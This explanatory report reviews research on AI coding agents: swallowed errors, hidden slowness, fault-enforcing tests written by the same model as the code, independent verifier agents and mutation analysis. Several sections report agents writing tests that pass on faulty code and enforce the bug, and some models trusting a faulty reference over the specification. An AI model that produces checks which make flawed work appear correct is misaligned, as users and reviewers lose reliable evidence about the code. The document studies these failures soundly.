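| Pattern the analyzer flagged | AI-attributed files | Human files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swallowed errors | 263 | 185 |
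| Safeguards relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Empty results that could mean "none" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |

Most of the excess came from swallowed errors. The last three patterns, which are closest to returning a default value instead of a result, were about equally common in both groups, and unsupervised background tasks were more common in the human files. The comparison therefore supports a claim mainly about swallowed errors, not about quiet failure in general.

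Even the narrower claim needs care, because a finding is an analyzer warning that hasn't been confirmed as a defect, and Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged behavior is intentional. The matching also didn't account for what the files were for. Code that contacts a payment service has to handle more errors than code that formats a date, so agents could have more findings simply because people give them more work of the first kind.

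A few unusual files can also have a large effect on the ratio. In Parris's earlier pilot, with 300 files per group, one human-written file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript. The pilot's overall ratio was 1.3, and Python showed almost no difference. The larger comparison used a better control group, but Parris reports its ratio without a confidence interval, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

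Parris did not test the proposed cause. Testing it would require comparing models before and after training on human ratings, which Parris lists as future work. Many human programmers also swallow errors, as the 185 findings in their files show, so models could have learned the habit from their code.

Parris also asked a language model to inspect three files in which the analyzer had reported 22 failed checks. The model passed 17 of them. Parris sees this as a sign that AI reviewers overlook the same failures that AI programmers produce. But nobody had established which of the 22 were real defects, so the model may have been right to pass some of them.

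### Slowness that small tests hide

Unlike Hoffman's ten-hour addition of 2 and 2, some programs are slow only when they have a lot of data to handle. Suppose the shop wants to find duplicate orders, and the agent writes a function that compares every order with every other one. For *n* orders with no duplicates, that takes

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

comparisons. A test with 20 orders needs 190. At ten million comparisons per second, the function finishes in about 19 microseconds, and nobody could notice a delay. With a million orders it needs about 500 billion comparisons, which would take almost 14 hours at the same speed. A function that kept a searchable record of the orders it had already seen could go through the list once. On the small test, the two versions would look identical.

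There is little evidence on how often agents write such code, and the findings cited here are opinions and anecdotes rather than measurements. Among the experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues surveyed, three described agents as suitable for writing high-performance code and nine as unsuitable. The practitioner sources in Fawzy and colleagues' review include warnings that clean-looking AI code can hide performance bottlenecks that appear only later.

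Trying the program in staging has the same weakness if staging contains only a few sample orders. A time limit on the test helps only if the test uses a realistic amount of data. With 20 orders, the slow function would finish in less than 20 microseconds and easily pass a one-second limit.

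## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

An agent often writes a function and its tests in the same session. The tests then check the code against the model's interpretation of the request. If that interpretation is wrong, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass despite it.

### One misreading in two places

The online shop's request said that orders of at least 50 ship free. Suppose an agent takes this to mean orders above 50 and writes a function and a test:

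```
def shipping(total, is_member):
    if is_member or total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping(50, False) == 5
```

This version handles members correctly, but it charges non-members 5 for shipping on an order of exactly 50, which should ship free. The test checks for that charge, so it passes. A user who notices the test may even be reassured that the agent checked the boundary.

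If someone later corrects `>` to `>=`, the test fails. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is corrected is a *fault-enforcing test*. Such a test can be worse than no test, because whoever repairs the function must work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. This one would also raise the suite's mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that tests detect, because it fails when `>` becomes `>=`.

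Sion and April write Ŝ for the builder's interpretation of the specification S. The builder derives both the program P and its own tests T_b from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, P can pass every test in T_b and still violate S.

When a model misinterprets a request, its tests can repeat the mistake in two ways. The model may misinterpret the request again when it writes the tests, or it may base the expected results on what the code does. Hiding the code from the test writer prevents the second problem, but the model can still misinterpret the request.

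### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Long before coding agents, engineers tried to catch faults by having several teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, the versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output they agreed on. Both methods depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

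Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

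The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they often failed together. If version *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of inputs and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If P₀ is the chance that no version fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the students' failure rates, and assuming the versions fail independently, that is about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

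Some of the students had made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

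About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults might be common, or might be more likely to survive debugging and testing. They also cautioned that they had studied only one small problem, and that their result did not mean that N-version programming was useless. Its proponents still disputed the experiment, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

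In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

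Using a different company's agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once and came from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures.

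These experiments compared programs with each other, but a test also compares two answers, the program's output and the expected value. If the same misunderstanding produced both, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Tests written with faulty code in view

Early studies of model-written tests mostly concerned models copying expected results from the code. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined four models on code from 24 Java projects. The models' expected results mainly captured what the program did, not what it should have done. Meaningful test and variable names helped the models, presumably because they convey some of the programmer's intent.

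*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports that tests improved slightly as the incorrect code shown to the model came closer to a correct version, with the bug detection rate rising from 58.8% to 61.2%. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) say the study's measure of how badly faulty code misleads models is flawed because it counted every test that passed on the faulty code as misled. In their own data, about 94% of such tests also passed on the corrected code, so those tests were uninformative rather than misled.

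Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied the sequence that agents commonly follow, which is to write code first and then tests for it. Five models wrote short Python programs, and the researchers kept the faulty ones whose faults were hardest to expose. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

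Adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the code made no significant difference. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or verify its own tests produced more tests but did not close the gap. Coverage would not have revealed the problem, because each model's tests executed more than 95% of the code's lines on average in both kinds of conversation.

Even without seeing the code, the models missed three quarters of the faults. They may have misread the description a second time, or they may not have tried the right inputs, since the researchers had deliberately chosen obscure faults.

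One smaller experiment had more favorable results for showing models the code. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) gave two older models an input that triggered a real bug and asked only for the check. When the models saw the whole faulty Java class, they wrote a check that failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one in 54% of cases, compared with 41% when they saw no program code. Much of that gain came from more of the checks compiling, so that they could run at all. Among the checks that compiled, the success rate was lower when the models saw the class, at roughly 70% compared with 83% when they saw no code.

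### Fault-enforcing tests in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Short exercises don't show what happens in a large project that already has many tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, widely used Python projects for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted small faults in the functions each pull request changed. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write a test that caught it. Each remaining fault therefore represented a detectable mistake that the project would have merged.

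For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the new code with the fault in it, and the difference between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines, which Charoosaei and colleagues ran on both the faulty code and the original, correct code. The two results put each test in one of four classes:

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
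| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Depending on the project, fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests differed a lot. SciPy's share of 16.9%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 8.4% to 26.2%. But in 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

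Some of these tests required behavior that looks plainly wrong. In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test requiring that error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault required some kind of error.

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and the test that enforced it through up to 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their faults. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

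The persistence figures come from a simulation in which the researchers reinserted each fault after every later change, and nobody was using the faulty software or reviewing the tests. The figures show that ordinary changes to a project rarely disturb a fault-enforcing test, but not how long such a test would last once users started reporting the bug.

In a deliberately harsh version of the experiment, the researchers combined faults from successive pull requests, with up to 24 present at once. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The projects' own tests demonstrably caught 14% to 30% of them and could have caught at most 34% to 57%.

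### The acceptance rule and the choice of faults

The share of fault-revealing tests is low in large part because of the rule for accepting a test. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code and executed the changed lines. A test that exposed the fault failed on that code, so the model was asked to revise it. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed when the turns ran out. Ordinary tools would have discarded them, reducing the share to zero.

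This rule is realistic because many tools apply it, but it keeps the study from isolating the model's judgment. A tool could instead report a failing test to the developer as a possible fault in the code. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend this and leave the comparison to future work. The model also had no written description of the change's purpose, so it had to infer the right behavior from little besides the code.

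The type of fault also matters. The faults in the Python projects were small mechanical edits, some of them unrealistic. Zhao and colleagues used 233 real bugs from Java projects, and their models wrote each test once and didn't have to make it pass. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests enforced the bug and 2.98% revealed it. That is a ratio of about 1.3, compared with 3.5 to 6.5 in the Python projects. The languages, models and acceptance rules also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the faults.

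Zhao and colleagues also showed the models the corrected code, which nobody would have in practice. Fault-enforcing tests fell to 0.46% and fault-revealing ones rose to 8.51%, so the faulty code had strongly influenced the tests. More capable models may be no less susceptible, since the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code.

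These percentages don't estimate how common fault-enforcing tests are in ordinary projects, because all the code tested contained a known fault. Ordinary projects also include code with no fault for a test to enforce.

### When agents have the specification as well

Agents usually work from a written request as well as code. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would follow the request when the code contradicted it. Each of its 291 tasks gives an agent one written requirement, a project's code and a reference implementation that may or may not meet the requirement. The agent must write inputs and checks for judging other programs against the requirement.

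Zhong and colleagues ran the checks on a correct program, a program that violated the requirement, and at least one valid alternative that differed only in ways the requirement allowed. The project's existing tests missed every violation. An agent's checks counted as *faithful* if they rejected the violating program and accepted all the valid ones.

In the main experiment the reference was always correct. On a subset of 100 tasks, the researchers ran the agents again with the violating program as the reference:

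| Agent and model | Caught the violation, all tasks | Rejected a valid program, all tasks | Faithful, all tasks | Faithful on 100 tasks, correct reference | Faithful on the same 100, violating reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% | 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% | 28% |
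| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% | 39% |

No agent was faithful on more than 63% of the tasks, even with a correct reference. Better inputs would have fixed only some of the failures. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to expose the violations that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had missed, the models' checks still failed to catch about three quarters of them.

When the reference violated the requirement, faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. If their own checks rejected the reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong, and their detection rates fell by about half and two fifths, respectively. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the program as wrong and kept detecting most violations. But their checks also tested for things that the requirement did not include, and they rejected the correct program far more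 often than before.

If anything, the scores are too high, because a few sample programs cannot reveal every unjustified requirement in a check. Claude Opus 5 wrote the violations and GPT-5.6-sol vetted them, although both models were also being tested. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the models' decisions on 98% of them.

### A verifier with a fresh context

Faulty code can mislead the model that writes its tests, and one remedy is to hide the code. Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of tests that revealed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share that treated it as correct behavior fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. Adding the description while leaving the code in view made little difference. Because the models based their descriptions on faulty code, the descriptions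 sometimes included the bug.

Sion and April propose separating the *builder*, which writes the program, from a *verifier*, which collects evidence about it. The verifier starts a new conversation without the builder's reasoning or tests. It writes tests from the specification alone, then reads the code and adds more. If a test fails, the builder receives the input that caused the failure and the requirement that was violated, but not the test itself, so it can't just write code to pass that test. The verifier doesn't repair anything, and a person decides whether to release the program.

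The study used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times. The researchers then measured how many of 46 faults, planted in separate reference versions of the services, each set of tests detected. They had registered their two main hypotheses and the analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favorable comparison afterward.

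| Who wrote the tests | What the tests were based on | Seeded faults detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

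The first hypothesis test compared the builder with the same-model verifier that read the specification before the code. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder did, the builder detected one more often, and they detected 34 equally often (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). All the differences came from two services. On the equipment loans service, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

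Unlike the builder, the verifier also had a second round of test writing, in which it saw up to six small faults that its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this extra work rather than from independence, although the verifier that used only the specification also did better than the builder.

A more basic limitation is that the study had no apparent case of the builder's code and tests sharing a misreading, because every program the builder produced passed the visible and held-out tests. The builder's tests instead missed some behavior that its code implemented correctly. In the payment service, for example, a request carries a key that prevents a retry from charging the customer twice. The builder correctly tied each key to the user, but its tests never detected a seeded fault that tied the key to a single login session.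 The study supports using a second tester to fill such gaps, but it did not test whether a second tester would catch a shared misreading.

This also limits what we can conclude from the study about using another company's model. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier did, and none more often. But a different model would help mainly because it might not share the builder's misreadings, and there were none in this study. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at this task. It also used only a little over half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the same-model verifier.

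The researchers' testing software also had a defect. It called every test without arguments, so tests designed to run on a list of values crashed on every program, including the correct reference. Of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had classed as invalid, 282 failed for this reason. The researchers discovered the defect when a builder left its code unchanged and reported that the errors came from the tests. The detection figures had excluded these tests, so if anything those figures understated the verifiers' performance. With the defect corrected, the main verifier detected 221 of 230 cases (46 faults in five runs each) and the builder detected 196.

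The defect had a larger effect on release decisions. If any failed test had blocked a program's release, the main verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Correcting the defect reduced this to eight, and removing every test that the reference failed reduced it to two. Both were blocked by tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters it could not encode. The specification neither required nor prohibited accepting them.

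Writing tests from the specification alone also exposed ambiguities before anyone had settled them in code. Verifiers that did this raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. On the documents and payments service, the same-model verifiers that began with the specification often raised the question of whether an empty payment key was valid, which the researchers had deliberately left open. The builder and GPT-5.5 never raised it. No model raised the question of whether an administrator could read other users' documents.

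## Mutation analysis as a measure of what tests would notice

Many experiments in the previous section judged tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests caught. Mutation analysis turns this into an adequacy criterion that a team can apply to its own tests. It is stricter than coverage because a test must run the faulty code and also check something that the fault changes.

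### How the score works

A mutation analysis tool first runs the tests on the original program, and all of them must pass. It then makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test *kills* a mutant if it fails on that copy. A mutant *survives* if no test kills it.

The tool creates the faults using fixed rules called mutation operators. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests by rewarding it for each new mutant it kills. Its operators swap arithmetic signs, shift comparisons (such as from "less than" to "less than or equal to"), exchange "and" and "or", change how the program updates a variable, alter constants, and insert signs such as a minus. Some other tools also delete whole statements.

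Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. These are called *equivalent* mutants. If a tool makes M mutants, E of them are equivalent and the tests kill K, then

mutation score = K ÷ (M − E).

Researchers often depart from this formula because E is hard to determine. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use language models to write the mutants. They remove duplicates but keep equivalent mutants in the total, on the grounds that there are few of them. *MIST-RL* first filters out some likely equivalents, then divides by all the remaining mutants. Scores from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable.

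### Six mutants of the shipping function

The shipping function from the first section ignores the rule that members ship free:

```
def shipping(total, is_member):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Its two tests use orders of 20 and 80 from non-members. The table shows the charges six mutants compute for those orders and for two others. A test using one of these orders kills any mutant that computes the wrong charge for it.

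| Change to the function | Order of 20 (expect 5) | Order of 80 (expect 0) | Order of 50 (expect 0) | Order of 49 (expect 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "At least" becomes "more than" | 5 | 0 | 5, killed | 5 |
| "At least" becomes "less than" | 0, killed | 5, killed | 5, killed | 0, killed |
| 50 becomes 51 | 5 | 0 | 5, killed | 5 |
| 50 becomes 49 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0, killed |
| 5 becomes 6 | 6, killed | 0 | 0 | 6, killed |
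| 0 becomes 1 | 5 | 1, killed | 1, killed | 5 |

The two original tests kill three of the six mutants, for a score of 50%. All three survivors move the free-shipping threshold slightly, and neither test uses an order near it. Adding a test for an order of 50 kills two more and raises the score to 83%. Adding one for an order of 49 kills the last. Coverage was 100% from the start, so it did not show that the threshold needed more tests. If the two original tests had not checked the results, they would have killed no mutants.

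The percentages depend on which mutants the tool makes. When totals are whole numbers, "more than 50" and "at least 51" are the same rule, so the table includes the same fault twice. If the tool made only one of these two mutants, the score would rise from 60% to 80% to 100%.

With all four tests the score is 100%, yet the function still charges members for shipping that should be free. The function contains no membership rule, so no mutant can change one. All four tests use non-members, and the score does not show this.

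Mutation analysis could reveal that gap only after someone corrected the function's condition to `is_member or total >= 50`. A tool could then remove `is_member or`, which would recreate the original faulty function as a mutant, and that mutant would survive because all four tests would pass on it.

### Why small faults might represent larger ones

Programmers make bigger mistakes than swapping a symbol, so mutation analysis relies on two hypotheses about how small faults relate to real ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls the first the *competent programmer hypothesis*. It holds that a competent programmer with a "good understanding of the task" will write a program that is either correct or close to a correct one.

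This leads to an argument that passing the tests can establish correctness. Let P be the program and Φ the set of programs close to it. Suppose that two conditions hold:

1. P gives the intended result on every test.
2. Every program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different result on at least one test.

Then P is correct. If it were not, then by the hypothesis, Φ would contain a correct program Q. Q would behave differently from P, so they would give different results on at least one test. Q would give the intended result on that test and P would not, which contradicts the first condition.

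The conclusion depends on Φ containing the correct program. The correct shipping function is arguably close to the faulty one, since it adds only one condition. If Φ included it, the second condition would require a test of a member's order below 50, and that test would expose the fault if its expected charge were right. But standard operators mostly alter or remove existing code. They don't add new conditions, and a tool that did would have an enormous number of possible conditions to cover.

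The notation matters too. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, which list every condition for every rule and mark the irrelevant ones "don't care". The faulty shipping function would look like this:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the total at least 50? | Yes | No |
| Is the customer a member? | Don't care | Don't care |
| Charge | 0 | 5 |

Budd and colleagues made mutants by changing one "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". One such mutant would apply the second rule only to customers who are not members, so no rule would cover a member's order of 20. Killing this mutant requires testing a member's order below 50, and so does exposing the fault. Where the Python function ignores membership, it has no corresponding entry to change.

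The second hypothesis is the *coupling effect*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It holds that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will also detect more complex ones. In their experiment, the tests killed every one of more than 22,000 mutants that each combined several changes. Offutt's further experiments, published in 1992, all supported the hypothesis. Both studies made complex faults by combining artificial ones, so the results do not show that the same tests would catch real mistakes.

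Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables in which no two rules have the same actions. Tests that kill every mutant with one changed entry will also distinguish the original table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. A table with *n* conditions and *m* rules needs at most 2*nm* such tests. A table with 20 conditions and ten rules would therefore need at most 400 tests, although its conditions can combine in about a million ways. The result can fail if rules share actions. In one example, eight tests killed every mutant of a table, but a different table passed the same tests and handled another input differently.

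It is unclear how well the competent programmer hypothesis suits code written by models. The hypothesis assumes that the programmer understood the task, but a model can write fluent code without understanding it. Many programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment computed the wrong circle, and swapping one symbol would not correct the calculation. Other mistakes by models could be tiny, such as reading "at least 50" as "more than 50". Settling the question would require measuring how much models' faulty programs differ from corrected versions. Even if the differences are often large, tests that kill many mutants might still catch the faults, as the coupling effect predicts.

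### Mutants that no test can kill

*Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes, gives a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A function returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by returning *a* if *a* < *b* and *b* otherwise. Replacing < with <= changes which number the function selects only when the two are equal, so the returned value is always the same.

Equivalence can also depend on the rest of the program. If every price in the online shop were an even whole number, no order could total 49, so the mutant that gives free shipping from 49 would behave like the original for every real order. A tool would have to analyze the prices as well as the shipping function to detect this.

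Budd and colleagues proved that no tool can recognize every equivalent mutant. For most programming languages, deciding whether two programs are equivalent is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The problem can arise even when the programs are as similar as a program and its mutant. So no method can always generate a set of tests that kills every mutant except the equivalent ones. If one could, anyone could decide whether a mutant was equivalent by running those tests and checking whether its results matched the original's on every test.

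A tool can still recognize some equivalent mutants, for instance when a compiler translates the mutant and the original program into identical machine code. The rest survive alongside mutants that a better test could kill, and someone has to examine the survivors to tell them apart. If a tool added one equivalent mutant to the six above and counted it in the total, the four tests would score 86% instead of 100%, and no further test could raise the score.

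### Mutants and real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether mutants represent real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five large Java programs, along with the corrected code and the developers' tests. For each fault, they began with a set of tests that missed it and added a single test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the expanded set should also kill more mutants than the original set.

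Some faults had several tests that exposed them, so there were 480 comparisons. The mutation score rose in 362 of them (75%), while coverage rose in 222 (46%). The mutation score also rose in 153 of the 258 comparisons where coverage did not change. Of the faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also killed a mutant that the earlier tests had missed.

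For the other 95 faults, the added tests killed no further mutants. Just and colleagues thought that better operators could have represented 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type or deleting a `return` statement. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63. Fixing 37 of these required changing or simplifying an algorithm, and fixing seven required deleting code. The others included numerical overflows and calls to the wrong one of two similar functions. Code generated from a misreading of the task may well need a different algorithm too.

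Adding a test that detects a missed fault may barely raise the mutation score. When the added test left coverage unchanged, it killed two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. In a program with 200 mutants, two mutants account for one percentage point. A suite that scores 95% could therefore miss a serious fault, even though adding a test that detects it would raise the score only to 96%.

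In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used older, non-AI tools to generate 35,141 sets of tests. For 194 faults, they could compare sets that detected the fault with sets that missed it. For 182 of these faults, the sets that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when they counted only mutants in code that both sets executed. In four of the five programs, mutation score was more closely related to fault detection than statement coverage was. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), an industrial study of almost 15 million mutants, also found that mutants were coupled to past high-priority faults.

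### The effect of having more tests

A large set of tests usually executes more code, kills more mutants and detects more faults than a small one, so all three figures can rise together because of size alone. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this using random sets of tests from large Java projects. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when they ignored size, but typically a low to moderate one among sets of the same size. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post about the study, concluded that the number of tests had most of the predictive value.

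Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness by counting the mutants that the tests killed, so their result is not direct evidence about real faults. They also compared many test suites for the same program, while a developer usually has only one suite to judge. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, compared single suites from many open-source projects and found that the share of statements executed predicted mutant kills better than branch or path coverage did.

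Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, then asked whether mutation score predicts the detection of real faults among test sets of the same size. The correlations were weak, but the sets with the highest scores detected significantly more faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. Both can be true if each fault is related to only a few mutants, as Just and colleagues' figures suggest. Most differences in score then have little to do with any one fault, but a set that kills nearly every mutant is likely to kill those few. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) returned to the dispute and proposed estimating the probability that a test set satisfying a criterion will detect a given fault.

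When a model writes the tests, their number is an even poorer guide to what they would catch. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had close to 100% coverage, but their mutation scores varied and were only weakly correlated with line coverage (0.11). Suites with more test functions tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), perhaps because classes that need more tests are also harder to test well. *MIST-RL* reports that when a small model wrote 20 tests for each task, the first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the full set's mutation score. Many of the later tests repeated earlier checks.

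### Tests from eleven models

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) uses model-written tests to revisit the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues. The same researchers ran the study of misleading Java code in the previous section. For this paper, they took 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) with real bugs from 17 Java projects. Eleven models wrote one set of tests for the faulty version of each method and another for the corrected version, producing 101,123 tests in total. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning. A set detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one.

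The first results are for tests that the models wrote after seeing the corrected code. Zhao and colleagues drew random samples of 100 methods with their tests, then calculated correlations across the pooled samples from all the models, across each model's samples separately, and across the overall averages of the 13 model settings.

| Relationship | All models pooled | Within one model | Across model settings |
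| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch coverage and mutation score | 0.38 | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Branch coverage and real bugs detected | 0.39 | Typically below 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score and real bugs detected | 0.48 | Below 0.4 | 0.86 |

Models with higher average scores usually detected more real bugs, so both coverage and mutation score can help researchers compare models. For someone who uses a single model, the middle column applies, and neither measure was of much use there.

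That column is limited because each model wrote only one set of tests for the corrected version of each method, so samples from the same model differed mainly in which methods they included. Some bugs are much harder to expose than others, and that difference could hide the benefit of more thorough tests. Just and colleagues compared different sets of tests for the same fault, which may be why they found a clearer relationship.

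The correlations across models are also uncertain because they rest on only 13 points. If the points were independent, a correlation of 0.86 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.96. More capable models might do better on every measure, so the correlation does not show that raising a model's mutation score would make it detect more bugs.

The correlation with real bugs also depended on how Zhao and colleagues calculated the score. It was 0.86 when they divided the number of mutants killed by the total number of mutants in a method. When they counted only the mutants that the tests executed in that total, the correlation fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the score's value in comparing models may therefore come from how much code their tests execute.

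Unlike the two earlier studies, Zhao and colleagues found little sign that the number of tests explained the results. When they limited every set to three, five or ten tests, the correlation across models between mutation score and bugs detected stayed between 0.70 and 0.83. They suggest the results differ because the sets were built differently. In the earlier work, adding tests from a project-wide pool almost automatically covered more code and more faults. A model writing tests for a single method produces more of them when the method has more behavior to test.

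The study used only Java projects and one style of prompt. Its models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Some of the projects' own tests may have been in the models' training data.

### Tests that fail on the current code

The results changed when the models wrote tests after seeing the faulty methods. Coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, whether Zhao and colleagues pooled the models, examined them separately or compared them. They did not calculate mutation scores for these tests, because mutation analysis requires every test to pass on the current code. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on that code, so it cannot count toward the score.

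One example comes from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. A method for comparing text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores the two in different types of object, but the faulty version treats them as different. A model shown the corrected version wrote a test requiring the two to be equal, but when shown the faulty version, it wrote a test requiring them to be different. A mutation analysis of the faulty code could use only the second test, which enforces the bug.

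The same thing happens with the shipping function. A test that expects free shipping on a member's order of 20 fails on the current code, so someone must remove it, change it or repair the function before the analysis can begin. A test that wrongly expects a charge of 5 passes and kills two of the six mutants. Together with the four earlier tests, it would score 100%.

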